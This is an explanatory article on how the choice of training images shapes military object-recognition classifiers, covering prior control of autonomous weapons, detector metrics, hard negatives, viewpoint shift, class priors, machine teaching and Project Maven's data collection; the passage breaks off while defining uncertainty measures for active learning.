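# Controlling a learning system in advance by choosing its training examples: object recognition in military cameras

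## Control before use, and how an image classifier is trained

In object recognition, a program finds and names things in pictures. Armed forces apply it to video from drones, vehicles, ships and fixed posts. The main program is usually a classifier, which assigns an image, or part of one, to one of a fixed list of classes such as "truck", "car" or "ship". Engineers collect thousands of pictures, label each one correctly, and run a learning procedure that fits the program to those labels, without anyone writing down what a truck looks like. Whoever chooses the pictures therefore has considerable influence over what the finished program does, perhaps years before a soldier switches it on.

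That influence is one case of prior control, which means shaping a system's behaviour before anyone uses it. For example, suppose a camera at a border post draws boxes around vehicles for a guard. An engineer who adds two thousand pictures of trucks in snow to the training set before the post opens is exercising prior control. A guard who sees the word "truck" over a haystack and dismisses it is supervising the system while it runs. Analysts who go through a month of recordings and count the mistakes are reviewing it afterwards. Their review is too late to change what the camera did that month, but it may lead to changes in the next version of the software, which would be prior control over that version.

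### Where the choice of data sits among other controls

"Prior control" does not appear to be an established term. The nearest one in the literature on weapons is "control by design". *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a research group, uses this phrase for control during design and development, and "control in use" for control during activation and operation. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, put the boundary at the engagement itself. They contrast "control-by-design", which people settle beforehand, with a "finger on the button" during a live operation.

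These terms overlap with prior control but do not match it exactly. Suppose that an hour before launch, a commander restricts a drone to one valley. Under the panel's scheme, this looks like control in use because it is part of activation. It is also prior control, because the commander does it before the drone starts work.

In 2018, a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, the GGE on LAWS, divided a weapon's life cycle into finer stages. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2020) lists them as early study, development, acquisition and testing, deployment (which includes training the users and planning the mission), use, and assessment after use. Prior control can be exercised at any point up to activation. Training data is mostly chosen during development, when hardly anyone knows where the system will be used.

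Designers and commanders can also control a system in advance by writing rules by hand. According to the ICRC, many air-defence systems work this way, with software that triggers the weapon if an incoming object moves within a certain range of speeds and along a certain kind of path. Designers and commanders can also limit where a system operates, how long it stays active and which types of target it may attack, or give it a list of protected buildings. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, classes such limits as control over the weapon's parameters, alongside control over its surroundings and control through human–machine interaction during use. Training data belongs with the parameters because it helps determine what the system will treat as a target.

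Anyone with access to the code can read a speed limit in it and argue about whether the number is right. A target profile that a classifier has learned can't be checked this way, because it exists only as the set of all images to which the software gives a high enough score, and no one has a list of those. According to the ICRC, the developer or user of a machine learning system does not know what the system learns. The designer chooses the examples but has to test the software to find out what rule it learned from them.

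A person supervising a system can respond to things that nobody foresaw, but human supervision of fast machines has a mixed record. Patriot, an American air-defence system, was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. SIPRI attributes them to the difficulty operators have in regaining their grasp of a situation when they suddenly have to take control in a crisis. The commander in charge asked how anyone could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When supervisors can do less, more depends on choices that other people made earlier. According to guidance from the University of York, people who lack the time, knowledge or skill to override a system need enough confidence in it before it operates.

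### From labelled pictures to a working classifier

Training starts with images, which a computer stores as grids of numbers. The numbers depend on the camera. A visible-light camera records reflected light in three bands, roughly red, green and blue, so a colour image has three numbers for each pixel. It captures paint, markings and shadows, but very little at night without a lamp.

A thermal infrared camera mainly records the heat radiation that objects give off, usually at wavelengths of 3 to 5 or 8 to 14 micrometres (visible light runs from about 0.4 to 0.7). It normally stores one number per pixel. It works in darkness, and a running engine stands out brightly, but painted markings mostly disappear, and a vehicle at the same temperature as the ground behind it can be hard to see. "Infrared" also covers cameras for wavelengths just beyond red, which record reflected light much as an ordinary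 camera does. A colour picture and a thermal picture of a truck may have the same label, but their pixel values, which are the classifier's only input, are very different.

In supervised learning, each training example is an image paired with a label that people supply. The model is a formula with adjustable values, often millions of them, called weights. It takes the image's pixels as input and returns a prediction, which is a score for each class, such as 0.70 for truck, 0.25 for car and 0.05 for ship. The weights may start out random, which makes the first predictions useless, or they may come from a pretrained model, one already trained on a large general dataset.

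The training program then compares the prediction with the label and computes a loss, a number that is larger the worse the prediction was. The usual loss for classification is the negative natural logarithm of the score the model gave the correct class, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. If the picture shows a truck, the loss is about 0.01 for a truck score of 0.99, 0.36 for a score of 0.70 and 2.30 for a score of 0.10.

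Calculus supplies, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss. The program nudges all the weights in those directions, moves on to the next small batch of images, and goes through the whole collection many times. No step in this involves telling the model what a truck is. In symbols, the procedure looks for weights w that make this average as small as it can:

L(w) = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂; w), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ) ]

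Here n is the number of training examples, x₁ is the first image and y₁ its label, f is the model with weights w, and ℓ is the loss on a single example.

The designer's intention can enter that formula only through the examples, the loss and the model, and most of it has to enter through the examples. Some can enter through the loss, as when a designer who minds a mistake about an ambulance more than a mistake about a car multiplies the loss on ambulance pictures by ten. Some can also enter through the model's structure, its starting weights and the way the engineers run the training. But the formula has no place for an instruction to recognise trucks by their shape and not by the road underneath them. A designer who wants this has to find pictures in which trucks and roads don't always appear together. Two teams with opposite purposes but identical files, losses and models would end up with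 the same classifier, apart from some random variation.

A low loss on the training images is weak evidence that a model will work on new ones, because a large model can nearly memorise the images it was trained on. Engineers therefore run a held-out test, in which they measure the finished model on labelled images kept out of training. This test can show that what the model learned carries over to new images of the same kind. The ICRC notes that developers can assess a system only against the test data they have, and that they cannot train it on every input it might encounter. If all the labelled images were taken at one base in one summer, the held-out test does not measure how the model performs in other places or seasons.

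### Finding objects, and scoring the result

A plain classifier gives one answer for a whole image, so it is of little use when a drone's camera shows nine vehicles on a road. For each candidate object, an object detector outputs a box marking its location, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Training a detector requires images with labelled boxes drawn around the objects, and a loss that penalises badly placed boxes as well as wrong classes.

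Most of the candidates are rubbish with low scores, so somebody has to choose a confidence threshold below which the software discards them. This is another piece of prior control, and an easy one to overlook, although some systems let the operator move it during use. Two measures describe the effect. Precision is the share of the reported boxes that are right. Recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found. Take an invented test on images that contain 100 trucks:

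| Confidence threshold | Boxes reported | Correct | False alarms | Trucks missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 57 | 3 | 43 | 95% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 19 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 150 | 93 | 57 | 7 | 62% | 93% |

Every row shows the same detector with the same weights. Whether three false alarms are better than fifty-seven depends on what a false alarm leads to, and training cannot determine that. The ICRC gives examples of both false alarms and missed detections in self-driving cars. Some cars have braked hard for hazards that were not there. In a fatal accident in 2018, a car's software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing the road, and the car did not brake.

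The confidence score is easy to misread. The ICRC asks what it means for a car's software to label something "94% pedestrian". The figure is an output of the model, on a scale shaped by training. It doesn't establish that 94 out of 100 objects with that score are pedestrians; someone has to check that by counting.

Testers also need a rule for how well a box must fit to count as "correct". They divide the area that the predicted box and the labelled box share by the total area they cover together. A perfect match gives 1, boxes that do not touch give 0, and a common pass mark is 0.5. The same error in pixels lowers the score more for small objects. If a perfectly fitting box is shifted two pixels sideways and two pixels down, the score is still 0.92 for a vehicle of 100 by 100 pixels, but only 0.47 for one of 10 by 10 pixels, the size a distant vehicle may appear from the air. With a pass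 mark of 0.5, the test would then record a miss and a false alarm even though the detector found the vehicle.

Average precision summarises precision and recall across thresholds in one score. Testers lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve, which lies between 0 and 100%. With several classes, they usually average the results. The score is useful for comparing detectors on the same images, but teams may calculate it differently. One may report it at an overlap of 0.5 while another averages over stricter requirements up to 0.95, which nearly always produces a lower number for the same detector. The score also covers the whole range of thresholds, while a system in the field typically uses only one. And an average over classes can be high even when the detector does badly on one class, possibly the most important one.

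### Advising an operator, or attacking without one

A detector only produces boxes. The same detector, trained on the same pictures, could be used in decision-support software or in an autonomous weapon system. Decision-support software shows the boxes to a person, who decides what to do. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

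Autonomy in this sense does not require learning or much sophistication. The ICRC observes that existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple hand-written rules, and it cites a 2017 SIPRI survey that found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system, and 50 used automatic target recognition to advise human operators. These numbers are now old. In 2019 the ICRC thought a software upgrade could be enough to turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one.

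The boundary is also blurry in use. SIPRI adapts a scale from Daniele Amoroso and colleagues. At one end, a person deliberates about each target before any use of force. Further along, the software offers a list and the person picks from it, or the software picks and the person approves. At the far end, the weapon attacks unless the person vetoes. Picking and approving keep the weapon under human control only if the person really considers the target. SIPRI warns that if operators approve the software's choices without considering them, the weapon may in effect be autonomous even though it appears to be remote-controlled.

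Controlling a weapon in advance does not stop it from counting as autonomous, at least under the wording that diplomats had before them in December 2025. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, and adds that a system still qualifies when a human operator has set the parameters of the target. Under this wording, a person could have picked every training picture and drawn the operating area on a map, and the weapon would still count as autonomous if it then chose and attacked its target unaided. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a definition, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The rules that will go with it are still undecided. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous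 weapons* (2026) reports that a conference in November gave the experts until 2028 to draft an instrument, which may or may not be binding.

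## How the chosen examples determine what is learned

A designer who shapes a classifier through its data has to decide which classes to list, how to label the pictures, which look-alikes and viewpoints to include, whether to add altered copies, and how many examples of each class to use. Each decision changes the loss that training minimises, and therefore the finished classifier. Many also have unintended effects, which make the classifier harder to control through its data.

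### The list of classes and the labelling rules

If a plain classifier's only labels are "truck", "car" and "ship", and its scores must add up to 1, it will divide the score for a picture of a tractor among those three, quite possibly giving "truck" a high score. An object detector with the same labels can treat the tractor as background and draw no box, but it can't label it a tractor.

The list of labels also determines which differences the model is trained to recognise. If a designer gives tanks and vans the same label, confusing them adds nothing to the loss. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on footage from STORE, a European Defence Fund project that is building a shared database of military images. Because the detectors had learned from civilian pictures, the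 team had to merge battle tanks, self-propelled howitzers, armoured personnel carriers, cars and vans into a single class, "vehicle". They point out that a human operator would then have to judge how threatening each detected vehicle is. A weapon that used these detections without an operator would have no label to distinguish a tank from a van.

Labelling rules determine what counts as an object, where its box ends, and what to leave unlabelled. During training, an unlabelled object counts as background, and the loss normally penalises any box the detector draws around it. Liezenga and colleagues dropped the labels for bicycles, tricycles and motorcycles from the civilian drone pictures they used for further training, so a motorcycle in those pictures counted as background. For the same detectors before this further training, the team had counted bicycles and motorcycles as vehicles, along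 with trains, boats and aeroplanes. There may be good reasons for either rule, but someone who reads only that a detector "finds vehicles" cannot tell which one it follows.

The score also depends on where the box ends. The STORE labels put the whole tank in the box, including the gun barrel, but detectors that had never trained on tanks sometimes ended the box at the hull. Suppose that, seen from the side, the hull is 7 metres long and the barrel extends another 3 metres. The predicted box then covers 70% of the labelled one, so the overlap is 0.70. That passes a test at 0.5 but fails one at 0.75, even though the detector found the tank. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that this kind of error matters in the field, but it lowers the score.

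Some datasets let the user choose which rule the detector learns. *SimD3* (Pandat, Muvva and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 178,639 simulated images for detecting drones, with birds included as a source of confusion. The dataset labels individual birds but not flocks. A designer can use these labels to make "bird" a class of its own, which trains the detector to find birds and tell them from drones. Or the designer can drop the bird labels, so that the detector only has to avoid reporting birds as drones. The two detectors would behave differently even though they were trained on the same images.

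### Near-miss negatives

Suppose a training set consists of 500 pictures of tanks and 500 of empty fields. The rule "there is a large metal object" gets every picture right, so nothing in training favours a better one. If we add 200 pictures of tractors and bulldozers, labelled "not a tank", the rule fails on 200 of the 1,200 pictures, and the loss falls if the model starts using turrets or gun barrels. Pictures of objects that resemble the target but belong to another class or to none are near-miss negatives, which engineers usually call "hard negatives".

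Work on borehole images in geology supports this account. *Breakouts* are places where rock has broken away from a borehole's wall, and several other features look much like them. According to *Breakout-picker* (2026), a network trained only on true breakouts tends to overgeneralise because it never has to distinguish them from look-alikes. Adding look-alikes to the training examples mainly reduced false alarms and had little effect on how the network outlined real breakouts. However, all the look-alikes came from one dataset, and the network still raises false alarms because, according to the paper, the examples don't cover every kind of look-alike.

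Designers can't easily guess which objects a detector will confuse. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) describes a way to find out by experiment. COCO is a large public collection of everyday photographs that many detectors train on. The researchers ran a strong detector on pictures from outside the collection, kept those in which it detected a COCO object with high confidence, and removed by hand any that really contained one. They were left with 3,772 pictures in 50 categories. Some showed dugongs, large sea mammals that few people would have listed as likely confusions.

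Near-misses don't always help. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find drones in thermal video, first on 20,000 simulated images and then on 100 real ones. In a second version, they added 19,875 ordinary colour photographs of birds to the first stage and 100 thermal images of birds to the second. The average precision of the largest model in the RF-DETR family rose from 71.3% to 72.3%, but the team treats this difference with caution because it did not repeat the runs. Faster R-CNN, an older design, scored about seven points lower with the birds added. The team suspects that the second stage did not undo what some models had learned from the colour photographs, which look very different from thermal images.

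A more basic problem with using these scores to judge near-misses is that the 3,000 test images contained no birds. The experiment could therefore measure whether bird pictures helped the detectors find drones, but not whether they stopped the detectors from reporting birds as drones, which is the usual reason for including them.

### Scenes and viewpoints

A model's performance at an angle missing from its training pictures is a by-product of how it fits the other angles. Shaya (2026) measured this performance in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, using radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. The radar pointed down at the vehicles at 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees below the horizontal. Shaya trained networks on some of these angles and tested them on the others, always with a total of 230 images per vehicle type.

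| Gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

Random guessing would score 2.5%. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on held-out images from that angle, so even the smallest gap between training and test angles reduced accuracy substantially.

Covering more angles did not help when the number of training images was fixed. With a gap of 15 degrees, average accuracy was 57.9% for networks with one training angle and 56.3% for those with three. Some combinations clearly reduced accuracy. In tests at 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees reached 71.0%, while one trained on the same number of images divided between 15 and 30 degrees reached 63.9%. The second network had half as many images from 30 degrees, the angle that mattered most. A designer who can collect extra images,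 instead of dividing up a fixed number, may well do better, but the experiment did not test that.

Shaya also tried a more realistic kind of gap, in which most vehicle types had training images at the test angle and a few did not. With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those few was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. The networks mistook most images of these vehicles for types that did have examples there. This makes sense, because every training image from that angle had carried one of the other types' labels. An army that photographs most vehicles from a new angle can therefore make its classifier worse at recognising the ones it could not photograph from that angle.

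These are radar images, and camera images may give quite different numbers. But the mechanism does not depend on radar, because it results from fitting weights to whatever labels appear at each angle. A difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use is called distribution shift, and a new viewpoint is one of the simpler examples.

### Altered copies

Engineers usually add mirrored, darker, brighter, blurred or slightly shifted copies of each picture to the training set. Each copy keeps the label of the original, so a model that changes its answer when the picture gets darker has a higher loss. Adding darker copies is therefore an indirect way to teach the model that brightness does not matter.

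The designer also has to decide how large the changes should be. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) describes detectors of rubbish floating in rivers, trained on images whose hue was varied only slightly (a setting of 0.015) and whose saturation was varied much more (0.7). Liiv and colleagues added random noise and blur to some of their simulated images because the program that generated the backgrounds made them smoother than a real camera would.

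New pictures can serve the same purpose as altered copies. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) uses generated pictures of military vehicles. The instructions for writing their captions keep the vehicle type constant and vary the camouflage, wear, mounted equipment, distance and viewing angle.

A model can also learn something false from altered copies. If a designer lets hue vary across the whole range, some copies of an ambulance will have a green or blue cross but still be labelled "ambulance". The model then learns that the colour of the cross is irrelevant, although a red cross has a protected meaning in war and a green one often marks a pharmacy.

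Simple alterations to an image can't supply information that the original lacks. A mirrored side view of a truck is also a side view, so it doesn't show the roof. Shaya used mirrored copies throughout, and accuracy still dropped steeply as the gap in angle grew.

### Class proportions

A designer who collects equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles also determines what the classifier's scores mean. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between 100 training images, 90 of which show tanks. It has to give them all the same score, and the average loss on them is lowest when that score is 0.90. A well-trained classifier's score therefore approximates the share of tanks among similar-looking training images. That share depends partly on how tanks look and partly on how many of them the designer included.

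Odds make it easy to separate the two. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. For an image x, Bayes' theorem gives

odds that x shows a tank = [P(x | tank) ÷ P(x | other vehicle)] × [P(tank) ÷ P(other vehicle)]

The first bracket says how much more often a tank produces an image like x than another vehicle does. The second contains the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone has looked at the image, and these depend only on the class proportions. Now write the equation once for the training set and once for use in the field. If tanks and other vehicles each look the same in both settings, the first bracket is identical. Dividing one equation by the other removes it:

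odds in use = odds in training × (prior odds in use ÷ prior odds in training)

In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker derive the equivalent formula for any number of classes. It multiplies each class's score by the class's new proportion, divides by the old proportion, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a tank classifier is trained on half tanks and half other vehicles, so the prior odds of a tank in training are 1. The army then points the camera at a road where one vehicle in 100 is a tank, so the prior odds there are 1/99. The classifier gives a vehicle a score of 0.90, or odds of 9. On this road, the odds are 9 × 1/99 ≈ 0.091, so the probability that the vehicle is a tank is 0.091 ÷ 1.091 ≈ 0.083, or about 8%.

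That result looks wrong to many people at first, but we can check it by counting. In an example with 10,000 passing vehicles, the classifier raises an alarm for 90% of the tanks and 10% of the other vehicles.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| All vehicles | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,080 alarms, 90 (8.3%) are correct. If half of the 10,000 vehicles had been tanks, the same classifier, with the same weights and error rates, would have raised 4,500 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so 90% of its alarms would have been correct.

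Training on equal numbers of pictures with and without tanks gives tanks more weight in the loss, which pushes the model to learn what they look like. If only one picture in 100 showed a tank, a program that never answered "tank" would be right 99% of the time, and the few tanks would contribute very little to the loss. After balanced training, the designer can correct the scores or, with two classes, raise the threshold. On the road in the example, a vehicle must score 0.99 to have an even chance of being a tank.

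Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data with two classes. They trained a small neural network on 500 examples of each class, then varied the class proportions in the test set. When one class made up only 10% of the test set, the uncorrected network was right 90.1% of the time, and correcting for the true proportions raised this to 94.0%. When the proportions were equal, as in training, both versions scored 87.0%. They also devised a way to estimate the new proportions from unlabelled data. Their estimate for the 10% class was 14.7%, and correcting with the estimated proportions gave 93.6% accuracy.

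This was a favourable case, because the examples within each class came from the same source throughout. The formula corrects for how common tanks are and assumes that they look as they did in training. If the tanks on the road are under camouflage nets that the training set lacked, knowing exactly how common they are will not correct the scores. The proportions may also keep changing. A camera might see one tank in 1,000 vehicles for a month and then a column made up almost entirely of tanks. Developers cannot fix a changing proportion in advance, so someone has to keep estimating it while the system is in use.

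Weights in the loss affect the scores in the same way as class proportions do. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), the weights determine the class proportions assumed in the scores. If a designer multiplies the loss on ambulance pictures by ten, the classifier's odds for "ambulance" will be about ten times too high, so a score of 0.50 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.09. The software will report an ambulance more readily, as the designer wanted, but the score will mislead anyone who reads it as a probability without knowing about the weights.

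### Machine teaching, and why it doesn't carry over to deep networks

All these choices adjust a dataset by rule of thumb. Researchers in a field called machine teaching instead assume that the teacher already knows exactly what a learner should learn, and look for the smallest training set that will produce that result.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner that has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. Numbers below the threshold have the label "no" and all others have the label "yes". The learner only uses rules of this form and picks any threshold that fits its examples. The goal is a threshold within 0.001 of the correct one.

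With random examples, the learner needs about 1,000, because the threshold must lie between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes", and n random numbers leave gaps of about 1/n on average. A learner that chooses which numbers to ask about needs only about ten. It asks about the middle of the remaining interval and discards half each time, so ten questions reduce the interval to 1/1,024. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples. If the threshold is 0.3, the teacher can label 0.2996 "no" and 0.3004 "yes", and any threshold that fits both is close enough. Two examples would still be enough for an accuracy of one in a million.

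This is pure prior control, because two well-chosen examples fix the result. But the teacher has to know the right threshold, and has to know that the learner is looking for one. If the learner could choose any set of numbers as its "yes" region, it could answer "yes" or "no" for every number except the two it had seen.

*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the teaching dimension of a set of possible rules as the number of examples a teacher needs, for the hardest rule in the set, to rule out all the others. The examples must work for every learner that picks a rule from the set that fits them, so the teacher needs to know the set of rules but not the learning algorithm.

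One construction shows that even a very simple rule can be hard to teach when the learner might pick many similar rules instead. Suppose the possible rules are "every item is a yes" and, for each item, "every item is a yes except this one". To teach the first rule, the teacher has to show every item, because each example eliminates only one of the other rules.

Similarly, a deep network large enough to nearly memorise its training images can represent a rule together with a huge number of exceptions. Many settings of its weights fit the same images but give different answers for new ones. The setting the network ends up with depends on the starting weights and the details of the training procedure. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) notes that the earlier theory cannot be applied to modern learners, which select one rule by optimisation. To teach these learners, the teacher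 also has to know the algorithm.

Even a small error about the algorithm can make a learner with a single weight learn the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that fits a line through the origin and whose algorithm pulls the slope towards zero, with a strength set by a fixed number, the "shrinkage". From a single example (x, y), the learner computes the slope xy ÷ (x² + shrinkage). Suppose the teacher wants it to learn a slope of 1. If the shrinkage is 1, the teacher can show x = 1 with y = 2, and the learner computes 2 ÷ 2 = 1. (The example is false, since y would be 1 on the true line, but the larger y makes up for the shrinkage.) If the shrinkage is actually 2, the same example gives a slope of 2 ÷ 3, which is a third too low.

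A teacher who knows little about the learner may need many more examples. Suppose a learner classifies vehicles by one measurement, but the teacher doesn't know whether it is length, height or engine heat. If the teacher knew which, two vehicles near the boundary would be enough. But the vehicles nearest the boundary in length may not be the nearest in height, so the teacher may need different examples for each measurement. *Teaching a black-box learner* constructs a case of this kind in which the only training set that works for every possible measurement is the entire collection.

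The paper also proposes a solution, in which the teacher tests the learner between lessons and chooses new examples from its mistakes. Engineers do something similar when they train a detector, look at its false alarms and add pictures of whatever caused them. In the paper's setting, the paper's method produces a training set not much larger than the ideal one. The guaranteed limit is the ideal size multiplied by two logarithms, one of the number of items and the other of the number of rules that the learner might choose. For a network with ten million weights of 16 bits each, the second logarithm could be as large as 160 million (in base 2), so the guarantee is useless in practice. The teacher must also check the learner's answer on every item. That's possible for a fixed collection of images, but nobody can list the images that a camera will capture in the field.

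Finding the smallest teaching set would be hard even for a teacher who knew the learner perfectly. Goldman and Kearns showed that this task is equivalent to minimum set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proved that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-hard even when each rule is the overlap of two regions with flat boundaries. NP-hard means that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. This is a lesser obstacle in practice, since a designer could accept a training set that is larger than necessary.

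The more serious difficulty with images is that people can say whether a given picture shows a truck, but nobody can write down the boundary between trucks and other things among all possible grids of pixels. Designers therefore can't place two examples on either side of that boundary, and can only choose examples that seem relevant.

### What one change of data did to eight families of detectors

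Liezenga and colleagues examined whether freely available data could stand in for scarce military data. They took eight families of detectors, six from the YOLO series and two from another design called DETR. All had been pretrained mostly on ground-level pictures. The team tested every model before and after fine-tuning it on VisDrone, a civilian dataset of pictures that drones took over Chinese cities and suburbs.

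The test used 3,316 frames from 80 STORE videos, with labels on 5,414 people and 5,269 vehicles. The dataset is not public, so the team could be sure that none of the detectors had trained on it. The table gives the average precision (in per cent, at an overlap of 0.5) of five of the detectors before and after fine-tuning.

| Detector | Views from the air | Views from the ground | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|
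| RT-DETR, medium | 17.5 → 27.1 | 26.9 → 18.9 | 27.1 → 26.7 |
| RT-DETR, large | 18.7 → 25.8 | 29.7 → 21.9 | 29.3 → 27.3 |
| D-FINE DETR | 16.9 → 23.4 | 26.2 → 19.9 | 26.2 → 25.7 |
| YOLO-World | 15.8 → 19.2 | 28.3 → 14.6 | 27.1 → 20.6 |
| YOLO11 | 13.3 → 18.8 | 26.7 → 10.6 | 24.5 → 16.9 |

After fine-tuning, the best models in every family improved on views from the air and got worse on views from the ground. The medium RT-DETR gained 9.6 points on aerial views and lost 8.0 on ground views, while its score on all frames barely moved, from 27.1 to 26.7. (The overall score isn't an average of the other two, because testers rank the boxes from all frames together.) Someone who looked only at the overall score would conclude that fine-tuning had made almost no difference.

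Training on views from above may have made the detectors better at those views and worse at views from the ground. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the air and ground footage differed in more than viewpoint. All the air footage came from a military site at Fontevraud in France, and all the ground footage from near Kongsberg in Norway. Part of the dataset shows snow and part shows a milder, rainier climate. The objects also looked smaller from the air. Fine-tuning on Chinese cities might have made a detector worse at Norwegian scenes whatever the height of the camera. Fine-tuning clearly caused the changes, since each before-and-after comparison uses the same frames. Measuring how much of the difference is due to viewpoint would require filming from the air and from the ground at both places, a mix that Liezenga and colleagues say they would have preferred.

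They conclude that training on military images is still crucial. This is plausible, since no model reached 30% on either kind of view, and none reached 10% on small objects seen from the air under the stricter average over overlaps up to 0.95. But none of the models compared had trained on STORE footage, so the results show how far civilian data fell short but not how much military data would have added.

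## Building a training set for military cameras

Before military images can be used for training, someone usually has to record video, decide which objects matter, choose frames, draw boxes around the objects, settle doubtful cases and send the result to developers. Different people usually do these jobs, often in different organisations, and many of their decisions are hard for the next person to undo.

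In the American programme Project Maven, the choice of training examples began before any video had been labelled. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up the project in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video. In his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work told a new team to organise a labelling effort and to bring algorithms into service in 90-day sprints. He also specified that the video would come from tactical and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against Islamic State. That decision settled most of the cameras, heights and landscapes that Maven's first detectors would learn from.

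### Recording the video

The footage came from drones such as the ScanEagle and the Reaper. Allen (2017) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one such drone produced many terabytes a day. A team of analysts working round the clock could study only a fraction of that, and most of the data disappeared without anyone looking at it. The crews had pointed their cameras wherever the mission required, so a designer who later picks training examples from such an archive can choose only from footage of those places, and only from recordings that somebody kept.

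Sometimes nobody has kept the data a training set needs. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven, describes how the team tried to build an algorithm for hunting submarines and found that the navy wiped the hard drives on its P-8 patrol planes after each mission. Maven got the data after some resistance from the navy, and added hundreds of thousands of inputs from port cameras, boats, infrared systems and other sources. The navy presumably wiped the drives for security or to free storage, but until the rule changed, it also limited what an algorithm could learn about submarines.

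Old recordings lose much of their value when the campaign changes. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that Maven's algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. American staff gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. A column like that quickly supplies many pictures of tanks, but they all show tanks in a line in late winter, so they probably taught the algorithms less about a tank parked under trees in July.

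Later, the Pentagon collected a huge amount of imagery from the Indo-Pacific region, mainly of Chinese vessels, for software that would run on drones. According to Manson, some commercial suppliers said that their own algorithms were fine and that they didn't need to work with Maven. She thinks the quarrel was essentially about whose data should train the algorithms, and how much of it.

### Writing the class list

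The Pentagon itself wrote Maven's first list of object classes. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, said in July 2017 that the immediate focus was 38 classes, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He said they represented the kinds of things the department needed to detect, especially in the fight against Islamic State.

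A team can add a class later, but annotators then have to go through the old images again, which takes more work the longer labelling has run. If a team has labelled 150,000 images with "truck", "car" and "person" and then adds "ambulance", training will treat the ambulances in those images as trucks, cars or background until annotators find and relabel them.

Even specialists can put a vehicle in a questionable group. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, a paper from TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, sorts 15 types of military vehicle into five broader groups. It lists the CV90 under "battle tank", although most versions are infantry fighting vehicles, which carry soldiers. This did no harm there, because the detector learned the 15 separate types. But if a developer trained a detector on only the five groups to save effort,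 it would learn to report troop carriers as tanks.

### Choosing which frames to label

A truck that stays in view for one minute appears in 1,800 frames of video shot at 30 frames a second, nearly always from the same angle, so labelling every frame would waste effort. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, prepared five public datasets in which drones had filmed the same scenes in colour and in thermal infrared. In one dataset, consecutive frames differed so little that the team kept only every tenth. From another, it took every frame with labelled vehicles and an equal number without, which reduced the work and also meant that half the selected frames contained labelled vehicles.

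A dataset can also lose frames unintentionally. To reuse labels across the two cameras, the team had to line up each colour picture with its thermal partner, and it discarded pairs that the software could not match well enough. These pairs most often had dark colour pictures, so the finished dataset lost some of its low-light scenes. Seeing in low light is one of the main reasons for having a thermal camera.

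Engineers use active learning to focus annotators' time on the frames that should improve the model most. They train a first model on a small labelled set, run it on the unlabelled frames, and send annotators the ones with the most uncertain scores. Then they retrain and repeat. Zhu and colleagues' learner used the same idea to find a threshold with ten questions instead of 1,000 examples. Each answer halved the range where the threshold could be, but labelling an image doesn't narrow the possibilities so neatly.

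"Most uncertain" needs a definition. One choice is the margin, which is the difference between the two highest scores. Another is the entropy, which for scores p₁, p₂, … is

−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

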